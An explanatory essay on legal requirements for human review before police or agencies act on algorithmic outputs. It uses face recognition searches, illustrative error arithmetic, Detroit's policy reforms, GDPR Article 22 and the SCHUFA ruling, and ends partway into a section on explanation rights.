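# Human review before the state acts on an algorithm's output: what the law requires and whether it works

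## What human review is meant to do, and the steps between an output and an arrest

Human review means that a person examines something software has produced, such as a match, a score, an alert or a drafted report, before a public authority acts on it. Many laws and police policies require this before coercive action, which is anything the state imposes on a person against their will, such as an arrest, a detention, a search, a fine, the recovery of a debt or removal from the country. Such a rule is a human review requirement. The usual justification is that software makes mistakes that a person might notice. Lawmakers also want somebody to answer for the decision, and many people think nobody should lose their liberty unless a human being has considered the case.

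Whether human review does any of this depends on who does the reviewing, what they look at, and when. Police use of face recognition is a useful example because many people handle the case between the software's output and the arrest.

### From a photograph to an arrest

Suppose a shop's camera films a robbery and nobody knows who the robber is. A detective sends a still from the video to a specialist unit. The still is the probe image, the picture of an unknown person that police submit to a face recognition search. So far the detective has decided only that the face is worth searching for. Under the New York City Police Department's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), the specialist who receives the request must check that its purpose is permitted and that the picture is good enough to compare. If the picture is not good enough, the detective can send another.

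The software then converts the face into a string of numbers and compares it with the strings for the photographs in a database, which in New York holds arrest and parole pictures. Each comparison produces a score for how similar the two faces are, and the software ranks the similar faces by score in a candidate list. In an example from *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), an evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Pat ranks first with 3.142, followed by Bob with 2.998, Ben with 1.602 and Zeke with 0.707. According to Garvie (2023), real lists contain anywhere from zero to hundreds of photographs, depending on the quality of the probe image and how the agency has configured the system.

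Face recognition products score similarity on different scales, and a score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests, reported the scores that four algorithms gave to photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision returned 0.4118, a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. A 2014 algorithm from Cogent Thales returned 2521, a failure because about 48% of pairs of different people would score at least as high.

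An investigative search also tends to return candidates even when the right person is not in the database. NIST explains that operators set the minimum score at zero and ask for a fixed number of candidates, so the search returns a full list and a person always has to sort through it.

An analyst sees the probe image beside the candidates' photographs and decides which candidate, if any, is a likely match. In New York, the analyst compares eyes, ears, nose, mouth, hairline, scars and tattoos. Other analysts then review the choice, and a supervisor approves or rejects it. A Detroit police directive requires a second examiner and a supervisor to sign off on a match. The directive is attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), which closed a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest. But these reviewers all look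 at the same photographs, so a close lookalike who deceives one of them may well deceive the next.

The detective gets back a report with a name on it. New York's report includes the probe image and a notice that the match does not amount to probable cause, the level of evidence the US Constitution requires for an arrest or a warrant. SWGDE, a standards group for digital forensics, also treats a search as a way to narrow down the candidates, not as a positive identification. Detroit's report must also disclose defects in the probe image, any edits to it, and the date of the database photograph. Detroit's form has a space for the number of pictures the search returned but none for their scores, so a detective who reads that Pat is the lead would not learn from the form that Bob scored almost as well. The detective now decides whether to pursue Pat. The detective's job at this stage is to find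 corroboration, which is evidence against Pat that does not come from the search, such as DNA or phone location records.

The detective may also arrange a photo lineup, in which an eyewitness looks at pictures of the suspect and other people ("fillers") and decides whether the robber is among them. The lineup may not be an independent check on the face search. The software has searched a database and picked somebody who resembles the robber. A witness who sees that person among five fillers is likely to choose them, guilty or not, because they look most like the face the witness remembers. Phil Mayor, a lawyer for the man who sued Detroit, described the result in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) as "a rigged lineup". Detroit's rules now forbid a photo lineup unless a supervisor has confirmed that reliable evidence apart from the face search points to the suspect. The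 witness must see at least six pictures, one at a time, and the officer who shows them must not know which one is the suspect.

Then comes the warrant application. In Detroit two commanding officers must first approve it in writing, and the report on the face search must go with the request. A judge reads the application and decides whether the facts in it amount to probable cause. The judge depends on what the police have put on paper, and may never see the candidate list. The officers who make the arrest need only a warrant with Pat's name on it. (American police can also arrest without a warrant if they have probable cause; Detroit's two commanders must approve that route as well.)

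### Catching errors, answering for them, hearing the person

To judge whether human review works, we need to know what it is for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons a regulator might put a person into an automated process, including slowing it down and preserving jobs. Three purposes matter most for coercive action: catching errors, making someone answerable, and giving the affected person a hearing.

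Errors can go uncaught when nobody reviews a system's output, as happened at Michigan's unemployment agency. Its fraud-detection system, MIDAS, flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not answer, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues recount that a later audit found an error rate of 93% in these cases. Where a person had reviewed the accusation, 44% were still wrong. The gap suggests that reviewers stopped some errors, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

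Making someone answerable requires much less of the reviewer. If a named supervisor signs, a court or disciplinary board knows whom to question, even if the supervisor signed without reading. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer who has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision can fairly bear responsibility. But they also borrow M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for a result they had no real ability to affect. A sign-off rule can give people someone to blame without catching any errors, and it can shield those who built or bought the system.

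A hearing lets a person learn the case against them and answer it before someone who can change the result. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, cites the US Supreme Court's decision in *Morgan v. United States* for the principle that the one who hears must be the one who decides. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related complaint that research on human oversight mostly examines whether the judge or caseworker exercises sound judgment. The paper instead examines whether the person subject to that judgment can still understand, question and reshape it.

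Pat has no chance to be heard between the probe image and the warrant. Every official involved could work carefully and catch most errors without asking Pat where they were on the night of the robbery. An official could also listen to someone for an hour and then follow the score regardless.

### Before the action or after it

Pat gets a chance to answer in court, after the arrest. Legal systems often rely on later correction like this, and it is tolerable for some coercive actions, such as fines, which an agency can repay with interest, but it can't undo a night in a cell. It is also less dependable than it sounds, because people may never contest the evidence. Mayor pointed out in ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* that people charged on the basis of a face search and a lineup often face significant pressure to plead guilty.

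*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives most weight to oversight while a system is running, when an operator can still step in before the output takes effect. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish between a gate and a switch. At a gate, nothing happens until a person approves, so the process waits if the reviewer is busy or absent. A switch lets a person stop a process that otherwise continues by itself. For example, if a system issues penalties automatically unless an official blocks them, every penalty goes out when the official is too busy to check or is absent.

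A gate guarantees only that somebody approved the output. Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate "however routine", and treat whether the reviewer can actually intervene as a separate question. Review before coercive action is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result, and uses them. Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without an examination that could have led to a different result. Nearly everyone who writes policy on the subject condemns rubber-stamping, but according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the policies offer no standard for deciding whether oversight is meaningful.

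Even a conscientious analyst with plenty of time can still rubber-stamp an output because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. The EDPS concludes that if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it.

One response is to require independent evidence as well, so that the safeguard does not rest on the reviewer's attention. Detroit's directive requires human review, shown by the signatures of two examiners and a supervisor. It also requires "additional independent reliable evidence" before an arrest or a warrant request, and a face search plus a lineup identification does not meet that requirement. Outsiders can check compliance with the evidence rule much more easily, because they can look for the evidence in the case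 file, whereas an audit years later could not establish how closely an examiner had compared two photographs. The settlement before the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan required the police to go back through arrests and warrants that followed face searches from 2017 to 2023 and record what independent evidence supported each one. An evidence rule is weakest in how it defines "independent", as the lineup problem shows.

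### Counting overrides and counting errors

To judge whether reviewers are paying attention, people often start with the override rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers change or reject. It is easy to compute from a system's logs, but it can be very different from the error-catch rate, the share of *wrong* outputs that reviewers change or reject.

Suppose 10 of an algorithm's 100 outputs are wrong and the other 90 are right. Reviewers override 5 of the 100, and each override reverses the output.

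| | Reviewers override 5 wrong outputs | Reviewers override 5 right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5 of 100 = 5% | 5 of 100 = 5% |
| Error-catch rate | 5 of 10 = 50% | 0 of 10 = 0% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 5 | 15 |

The logs would show the same 5% in both cases, even though the reviewers in the left-hand column halved the number of wrong decisions and those in the right-hand column increased it by half.

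A low override rate does not prove rubber-stamping either. If only 1 output in 100 were wrong, a perfect reviewer would override 1%. Once the number of wrong outputs is known, the override rate limits the share of errors that reviewers could have caught, since five overrides can catch at most five of ten errors. The error-catch rate can also mislead, because a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100% and be useless. It needs to be reported with the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject, which is 0 of 90 in the left-hand column and 5 of 90 in the right-hand column.

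Psychologists have long used this pair of measures for people who watch for rare events, such as radar operators. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same framework, signal detection theory, to people who oversee AI, with inaccurate or unfair outputs as the signal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates monitoring from intervention, and a review can fail at either. An analyst may have no visible cue that the match is wrong, perhaps because the probe image is too blurred to show a scar, or may notice the error but lack the means to stop the case.

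Measuring the error-catch rate requires knowing whether each output was correct, including those that nobody questioned, and few sources of evidence provide that. Calculations can show how much a check could achieve under stated assumptions, such as how rarely the person at the top of a candidate list is the culprit, but not how real reviewers behave. Statutes and court rulings establish what officials must do and what judges will accept as review. Case files show in detail how a mistake got past each person in turn, but they cannot show how often that happens because they usually come to light after something has gone wrong.

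Experiments can measure the error-catch rate directly because the researchers plant the errors, but the participants usually have no real caseload or suspect. Experiments are also costly. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe regulators as choosing between simple checklists that may be ineffective and resource-intensive empirical testing. Records from systems in daily use cover real officials and cases, but they mostly yield override rates, unless an audit later determines which outputs were wrong.

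## What argument and arithmetic show about a second look

How much a second look helps depends on how often the software is right and whether the second person makes the same mistakes as the first. An example with invented numbers shows both effects.

### Two analysts and 1,000 searches

Suppose police run 1,000 face searches, and the software returns 450 pictures of the offenders and 1,000 pictures of innocent people who resemble them. It would return 450 offenders if, say, half of the offenders were in the database and it found nine in ten of those. Of the 1,450 pictures, 31% show offenders.

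An analyst compares each candidate with the probe image and accepts 90% of the 450 true pairs and 30% of the 1,000 lookalikes. A detective therefore receives the names of 405 offenders and 300 innocent people. Although the analyst catches 70% of the errors, 43% of the people named to the detective are innocent.

A second analyst of the same accuracy then checks the 705 accepted candidates. Suppose the two analysts' errors are independent, so that one analyst's mistake on a pair does not make the other more likely to repeat it. The second analyst again accepts 90% of the true pairs and 30% of the lookalikes, which leaves about 365 offenders and 90 innocent people and raises the share of offenders to 80%. If the second analyst makes exactly the same errors as the first, all 705 candidates pass again and the share stays at 57%.

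| Illustrative figures | Offenders | Innocent lookalikes | Share who are offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's candidates | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |
| After one analyst | 405 | 300 | 57% |
| After two analysts, independent errors | 365 | 90 | 80% |
| After two analysts, errors halfway between | 385 | 195 | 66% |
| After two analysts, identical errors | 405 | 300 | 57% |

Analysts could plausibly make identical errors. If 300 of the 1,000 lookalikes resemble the offender so closely that any analyst would accept them, and the other 700 are easy to rule out, every analyst will accept the same 30%. Neither a second analyst nor a tenth would catch any of these errors. Hiding the first analyst's decision from the second stops the second from copying it, but doesn't make a close lookalike any easier to reject.

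Testing analysts one at a time can't reveal this problem, because their individual scores would be the same whether or not they make the same mistakes. A police force would have to give two analysts the same pairs, with known answers, and count the lookalikes that both accept. If each accepts 30% of the lookalikes, both would accept the same 9% if their errors were independent, and the same 30% if their errors were identical.

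Added checks therefore help to the extent that their errors are independent of those in earlier checks, and evidence unrelated to faces can help far more than another look at the photographs. Suppose phone records place 90% of the offenders near the crime, but only 1% of the innocent lookalikes. Using that check after the first analyst's review leaves about 365 offenders and 3 innocent people, so 99% of those remaining are offenders. The check is weaker if the database consists mostly of people arrested in the same neighbourhood, because more than 1% of the innocent will have been nearby. In the case that led to the wrongful arrest of Nijeer Parks, according to Garvie, the detective's only further step was to compare the suspect's photo with Parks's mugshot, which relied on the same resemblance.

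The result of a review also depends on how often the algorithm finds the offender. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the best algorithms find the right entry among 12 million people in 99.9% of searches when the pictures are good. If all 1,000 searches in the example had found the offender alongside one lookalike, offenders would have made up 75% of the people a single analyst accepted. But stills from shop cameras are often poor, and when the offender isn't in the database, everyone the analysts accept is innocent.

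### Lineups built around a search result

An eyewitness seems a better check than another analyst, because the witness saw the robber and not just a photograph. The Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups* recounts how the psychologist Gary Wells compares a lineup to an experiment, in which the witness's choice tests the investigator's hypothesis that the suspect did it. The fillers make it a real test because police know they are innocent, so a witness who guesses will often pick one and reveal the mistake. *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* (2026) calls such errors relatively harmless, whereas choosing an innocent suspect is dangerous because the police already suspect that person.

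This protection works only if the lineup is fair, meaning that the suspect does not stand out from the fillers (Carlson, Jones and colleagues, *Lineup fairness*, 2019). A face search undermines that condition. Standard advice is to choose fillers who fit the witness's description, such as a thin man in his thirties with a beard. The software picked Pat for resembling the robber, so Pat may also match in details that no witness would put into words. A witness who remembers the robber's face fairly well may therefore be *more* likely to pick an innocent Pat than one who remembers nothing. Most witnesses in criminal cases saw an unfamiliar person once, often briefly, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), so few can tell the robber from a close double.

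Suppose, again with invented numbers, that witnesses pick a guilty suspect in 60% of lineups. When an innocent suspect looks no more like the robber than the five fillers do, suppose witnesses still pick someone 60% of the time but choose evenly among the six, so they pick the suspect in 10% of lineups. Of the candidates accepted by the first analyst and then picked by a witness, 89% would be offenders, up from 57% before the lineup. If witnesses instead pick an innocent suspect in 50% of lineups because he resembles the robber, only 62% would be offenders. A detective who gives a witness's pick the same weight in both cases will be much too confident when innocent suspects are lookalikes.

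Detroit's lineup rules stop officers from hinting at who the suspect is, but they don't change how closely Pat resembles the robber. Police could look for fillers who resemble the robber just as closely. However, Carlson and colleagues warn that if the fillers are too similar, even a witness with a good memory may struggle. Henry Perritt notes in a law journal article on face recognition that investigators may also show witnesses the computer's matches as the photo array. Nobody in such an array is known to be innocent, so anyone the witness picks becomes a suspect.

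Repeating an identification procedure doesn't correct its errors. *Digital Detectives*, a study of witnesses who search for suspects online, describes a "commitment effect" in which people who have identified someone once are more likely to pick the same person again, whether or not they were right. If a witness chooses Pat from photographs and later points to Pat in court, the second identification adds little evidence that the first was correct.

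A lineup can still be informative. The witness may have noticed a scar that the camera missed, and a witness who rejects Pat gives the police a good reason to doubt the match. To measure how much a positive identification is worth, researchers could stage a crime and compare lineups where the innocent suspect came from a face search with lineups where the suspect did not.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

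Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies require. Officials defer to algorithms, and when they override them, they often replace a right answer with a wrong one. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and explaining an output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Agencies also create a structural difficulty when they adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

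But a check can be useful even if it is less accurate than the system it checks. Suppose a system answers correctly in 90% of cases and an official in 80%, with independent errors. If the official's view prevails whenever the two disagree, accuracy falls to 80%, the same as the official's alone. If the state acts only when both flag a person, an innocent person is at risk only when both are wrong, which happens 2% of the time. However, 28% of the guilty escape, compared with 10% under the system alone. Green's structural point is therefore stronger against rules that let officials substitute their own answer than against rules that let them veto an arrest.

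The fall from 90% to 80% also gives weight to the objection that the law trusts machines too little. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that lawmakers reflexively require a human in the loop despite significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields, including public administration.

Whether officials can catch errors is an empirical matter, and the evidence Green cites is mixed. Staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its mistakes. Green calls the extent to which better training and design could improve oversight "an open empirical question". Experiments with planted errors could help answer it, and Green proposes that agencies test how people use an algorithm before the agencies adopt it.

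Green also argues that review rules make flawed systems look safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and changing them raises the worries about accuracy and due process that led the court to insist on discretion.

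Green also cites Detroit, where the police chief acknowledged that the city's face recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. If that means 96 of every 100 candidates are innocent, only 11% of the candidates approved by an analyst as good as the one in the example above would be offenders. A second, fully independent analyst would raise that to 27%. When so few of the system's candidates are offenders, choosing a better system matters more than adding a reviewer.

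Green infers this legitimising effect from what policymakers and judges say, and does not measure it. An experiment could measure it by asking city councillors or voters whether they would approve the same system with and without a promise of human review. Green also thinks that police face recognition would be unjust even if it made no errors, and that effective review would only make it harder to oppose. Neither the experiment nor error rates could resolve that disagreement, which is about surveillance.

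### Blame without control

Review rules also influence who takes the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control over the system, which protects the system instead of the person.

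One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators did make the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor. But their control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and for weeks managers had put up with the clogged pipe that led to the accident.

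People do not always blame the operator when a machine fails. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the press reported a computer mistake. Elish points out that the technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain. An analyst who signs off a face match is more exposed to blame, since the signature suggests that the analyst could have stopped the case.

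After a wrongful arrest in Detroit, representatives of the three companies behind the face recognition system blamed the investigation. The police chief agreed that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to deploy the system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and that British and EU law should assign responsibility without "scapegoating".

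Elish studied press coverage of a few famous accidents and states that the subject is public blame, not legal liability. The cases show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is. Researchers could describe the same wrongful arrest to different groups, mentioning an analyst's signature only to some, and ask each how it would divide the blame. Disciplinary records could then show whether police departments divide it the same way.

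### What people can add

Crootof and colleagues share many of these criticisms but don't conclude that regulators should give up on human review. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A regulator notices that software is rigid and people are flexible, adds a person, and expects the strengths of both. The combination may instead have the weaknesses of both, along with new errors that neither would make alone.

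Many US states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids. The company behind it says its score does not replace a diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Even a doctor who knows the patient well and has the authority to disagree therefore has a strong reason to go along with the score.

Crootof and colleagues want regulators to decide what job the person is there to do and design the whole system around it. One job is to supply facts that the software lacks. A system that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, while the doctor may know that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A detective may discover that Pat was in hospital on the night of the robbery. Green answers that people give too much weight to whatever an algorithm highlights,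 and that agencies should fix or abandon an algorithm that leaves out something important. But no designer can list every possible alibi in advance. This supports review by detectives who go out and look for such facts, but gives little support to review by a second analyst who sees only the same two photographs. Researchers could test whether reviewers catch what the software missed by placing a contradictory fact in a case file and recording how many find it and act on it.

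An injured person can also sue a named decision-maker. Elish's argument suggests that this person may be the one with the least control, but a lawsuit can have wider effects, and the one over the Detroit arrest ended with rules for the whole department. It is less clear that the threat of a lawsuit makes reviewers more careful. The prescribing example suggests that fear of liability can push people towards the machine's answer. Comparing the share of errors reviewers catch before and after a change in liability rules would help settle this.

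The argument for a hearing does not depend on accuracy. Some people believe that a decision is more humane simply because a human made it. Crootof and colleagues think it may be more palatable to say that a person's involvement matters because it lets the affected individual explain their circumstances and contest the decision. No error rate could show that Pat doesn't deserve that chance. Researchers can measure whether people see a decision as legitimate, and Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which perceived legitimacy fell as AI's involvement in a legal decision grew. They add that a human presence might make a decision look more legitimate even if the reasons for it are bad, which is close to Green's complaint. The case for a hearing supports letting Pat answer the accusation before an arrest where possible, but it doesn't support adding a second analyst who never speaks to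 Pat.

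## European and British data protection law: when a decision counts as "solely automated"

European data protection law restricts decisions that are "solely automated", meaning that no person is meaningfully involved in them. It requires human review only indirectly, by attaching conditions to these decisions. Most of the conditions no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved. The law does not specify how officials must examine an output or how many errors they must catch.

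The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018. The GDPR does not cover police work on crime, so it would not help Pat. Police forces and prosecutors follow a companion law, the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680), whose Article 11 contains a similar rule. Unlike an EU regulation, which applies directly, a directive requires each member state to put the rules into its own law, so Pat would rely on the national law that implements Article 11.

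### The two rules, clause by clause

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The rule expressly includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or movements. Fining someone or refusing them a benefit has a legal effect.

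The leading judgment on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the credit bureau in the case. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right. An agency therefore breaks it by taking a prohibited decision, even if the person affected never complains.

Article 22(2) allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Only the second exception has much relevance to coercive action, which does not depend on the person's agreement. The regulation's preamble gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example of what a law may authorise. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act permits a fully automated decision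 if a law provides for it and leaves the official no discretion. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control.

Under Article 22(3), a person subject to an automated decision based on a contract or consent can at least obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The paragraph does not mention decisions that a law authorises, but the CJEU held that the authorising law must guarantee the same three rights. That law must also require the agency to use sound statistical methods and guard against errors and discrimination.

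The right to human intervention can be met after the decision is made. A state could therefore issue penalties automatically and have an official review only the cases of people who object. People who never open the letter would get no review, which was part of the problem with Michigan's unemployment system.

Article 22(4) adds stricter conditions for sensitive data, such as health records, ethnic origin, and biometric data that identify a person. The police rule resembles Article 22 but differs in several ways.

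| | GDPR, Article 22 | Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects covered | Legal effects, or similarly significant ones | Adverse legal effects, or significant ones |
| Exceptions | Contract, authorising law or explicit consent | Authorising law only |
| Minimum safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, a way to contest | Human intervention |
| Decisions based on sensitive data | Only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, plus safeguards | Permitted with suitable safeguards |
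| Profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data | No separate ban in this article | Banned |

The directive thus gives police fewer grounds for automating a decision, but it also guarantees a suspect fewer safeguards when a law authorises automation. Its preamble mentions giving one's view, receiving an explanation and challenging the decision, but a preamble guides judges who interpret a law and does not create rights by itself.

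### Which powers fall under which law

Which law applies depends on who is acting and for what purpose. The directive covers bodies with legal responsibility for preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, or for carrying out sentences, when they handle data for those purposes. Arrests on suspicion of robbery and searches for stolen goods fall under it.

The GDPR normally applies to tax assessments, the recovery of overpaid benefits, and decisions about visas or residence permits. It also normally applies to measures as severe as detention before removal from the country, if the authority detains the person under immigration law and not for a crime.

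The law that applies to an agency can also change with its purpose for using the data. In 2022 the CJEU held that the GDPR applied when a Latvian tax authority demanded data about people who advertised cars on a website, because the authority was not collecting the data for specific criminal proceedings. If the same authority opens a criminal investigation into one of the sellers, and national law gives it that power, the directive applies instead. Similarly, an immigration service moves from the GDPR to the directive when it stops checking permits and starts investigating people smugglers.

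It is harder to tell which law covers a fine. The CJEU accepted in 2021 that traffic offences can count as criminal offences for this purpose even where national law calls them administrative. A speeding fine from the police may therefore come under the directive, while a penalty for filing a tax return late comes under the GDPR. Someone who receives an automated fine may need a lawyer to find out which rule protects them.

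### What counts as a person taking part

The idea is older than either law. France's data protection act of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of human behaviour on an automated profile of someone's personality, even when the judge also had other reasons. Administrative and private decisions could draw on such a profile, but not as their *only* basis.

The EU's first data protection directive, adopted in 1995, followed the weaker version. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing that evaluated them. In explaining its draft in 1992, the European Commission warned that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a computer's result because it looks objective, and so abdicate responsibility. This describes automation bias, but a rule against decisions made without a person does little to stop a person from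 deferring to the computer.

European regulators tried to close that gap in guidelines known as WP251, which they finalised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

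In the guidelines' example of a decision that is not solely automated, a system makes what amounts to a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before deciding.

This is close to the definition of meaningful review used here, except that WP251 does not mention time. A supervisor with full authority, long training and only forty seconds per file could satisfy the list on paper. The guidelines also give no way to measure influence. An agency might cite its override rate as evidence of influence, but that rate also counts correct outputs that reviewers overturned.

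National courts have been willing to examine claims that people were involved in a decision. In a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud, a district court in Amsterdam accepted in 2021 that Uber's staff had made the decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in 2023 and found that the staff's part had been little more than symbolic. In a 2019 ruling on software that assigned teachers to schools, Italy's Council of State required a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or refuting the automated result.

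The Amsterdam reversal shows how much a ruling depends on the evidence the court demands. An employer can describe a review procedure in a page, and a judge who asks for nothing more will usually find human involvement. Nobody in either case measured how many wrong outputs the reviewers caught, and the law did not require it.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

A lender in Germany turned down a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

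OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. The commissioner declined to act, and OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, if it is based solely on automated processing, and if its effects are serious enough. The regulation does not define "decision", but its preamble states that a decision "may include a measure", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. To assess its effects, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Because the banks drew "strongly" on the score and it played a "determining role", the judges concluded that producing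 it was itself a decision.

Under this reasoning, the score is itself a decision, so a loan officer who considers the application afterwards does not make that decision any less automated. If the bank's refusal were the only decision, the officer might count as the human involved.

The judges worried that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection. OQ could not then have demanded an explanation of the score's logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could not have got one from the bank either, because a bank generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores. Two organisations could therefore avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The ruling did not make credit scoring unlawful in itself, and it left the German court to examine whether national law authorised it.

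### How far the ruling reaches a match or a risk score

Public agencies also buy or build scores and pass them to staff, so the ruling is relevant to them. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague had left open whether a risk report from SyRI, a Dutch system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud, was an automated decision. The court found that the report significantly affected a person's private life, and it struck down the SyRI legislation on human rights grounds.

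Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied SCHUFA within weeks. The public employment service wanted to sort jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work, and an adviser was meant to make the final decision. In December 2023 the court sent the case back to the lower court because the outcome depended on how far the score would determine the advisers' decisions in practice, and an instruction that staff remain free to disagree was not enough to resolve that question.

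SCHUFA applies less directly to police outputs because it interprets the GDPR, not the directive that covers police. The two rules are worded similarly enough that the CJEU would probably give "decision" a similar meaning in both, but it did not have to decide that in SCHUFA.

In the worked example of 1,000 face searches, the software returned 1,450 candidates and the analyst accepted 705. Because the analyst rejected about half the faces, the software's list did not determine who became a suspect. If analysts forwarded whoever ranked first, their role would be nominal and the ranking would in effect be the decision. The argument that a decision is solely automated is also stronger when a system returns a single alert, such as an instruction to stop a particular car, and officers nearly always act on it.

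The ruling changes little for the detective who receives Pat's name. An analyst chose Pat from the list, so the identification is not solely automated, even if the detective follows it without thinking. Article 11 would not cover the detective's failure to look for an alibi. If an analyst has made a real comparison, others can later rubber-stamp the result without breaching the rule.

The finding that banks follow a score in "almost all cases" raises another difficulty. It is close to a finding of a low override rate, and a careful officer who checks a highly accurate system will also rarely override it. A court deciding whether an output plays a determining role should therefore look at what reviewers examined as well as how often they agreed.

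Critics can fairly object that the ruling blurs the line between a decision and advice, because whether SCHUFA "decides" now depends on how lenders use its scores, which it does not control. The same score might be a decision at a bank that always follows it and advice at a bank that reads the whole file. It is also unclear what human intervention would mean at the agency, where an employee can recheck the calculation but cannot grant the loan.

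A broad reading would have odd results in criminal investigations. Officers rarely ignore a hit in a DNA database, so the hit might count as a decision about the person it names, although people think of it as evidence. Police could still use the hit if a law authorised it, but legislators would have to write the safeguards.

The answer to the objection is that advice people nearly always follow can do as much damage as an order. That answer is convincing where one organisation produces the score and another acts on it, because otherwise neither has to explain anything. It is weaker where a single police force holds both the match and the case file, because the WP251 test already covers an officer who adds only a signature.

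### What an agency has to explain

A person can contest an automated decision only if they know roughly how it was made. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the CJEU interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025.

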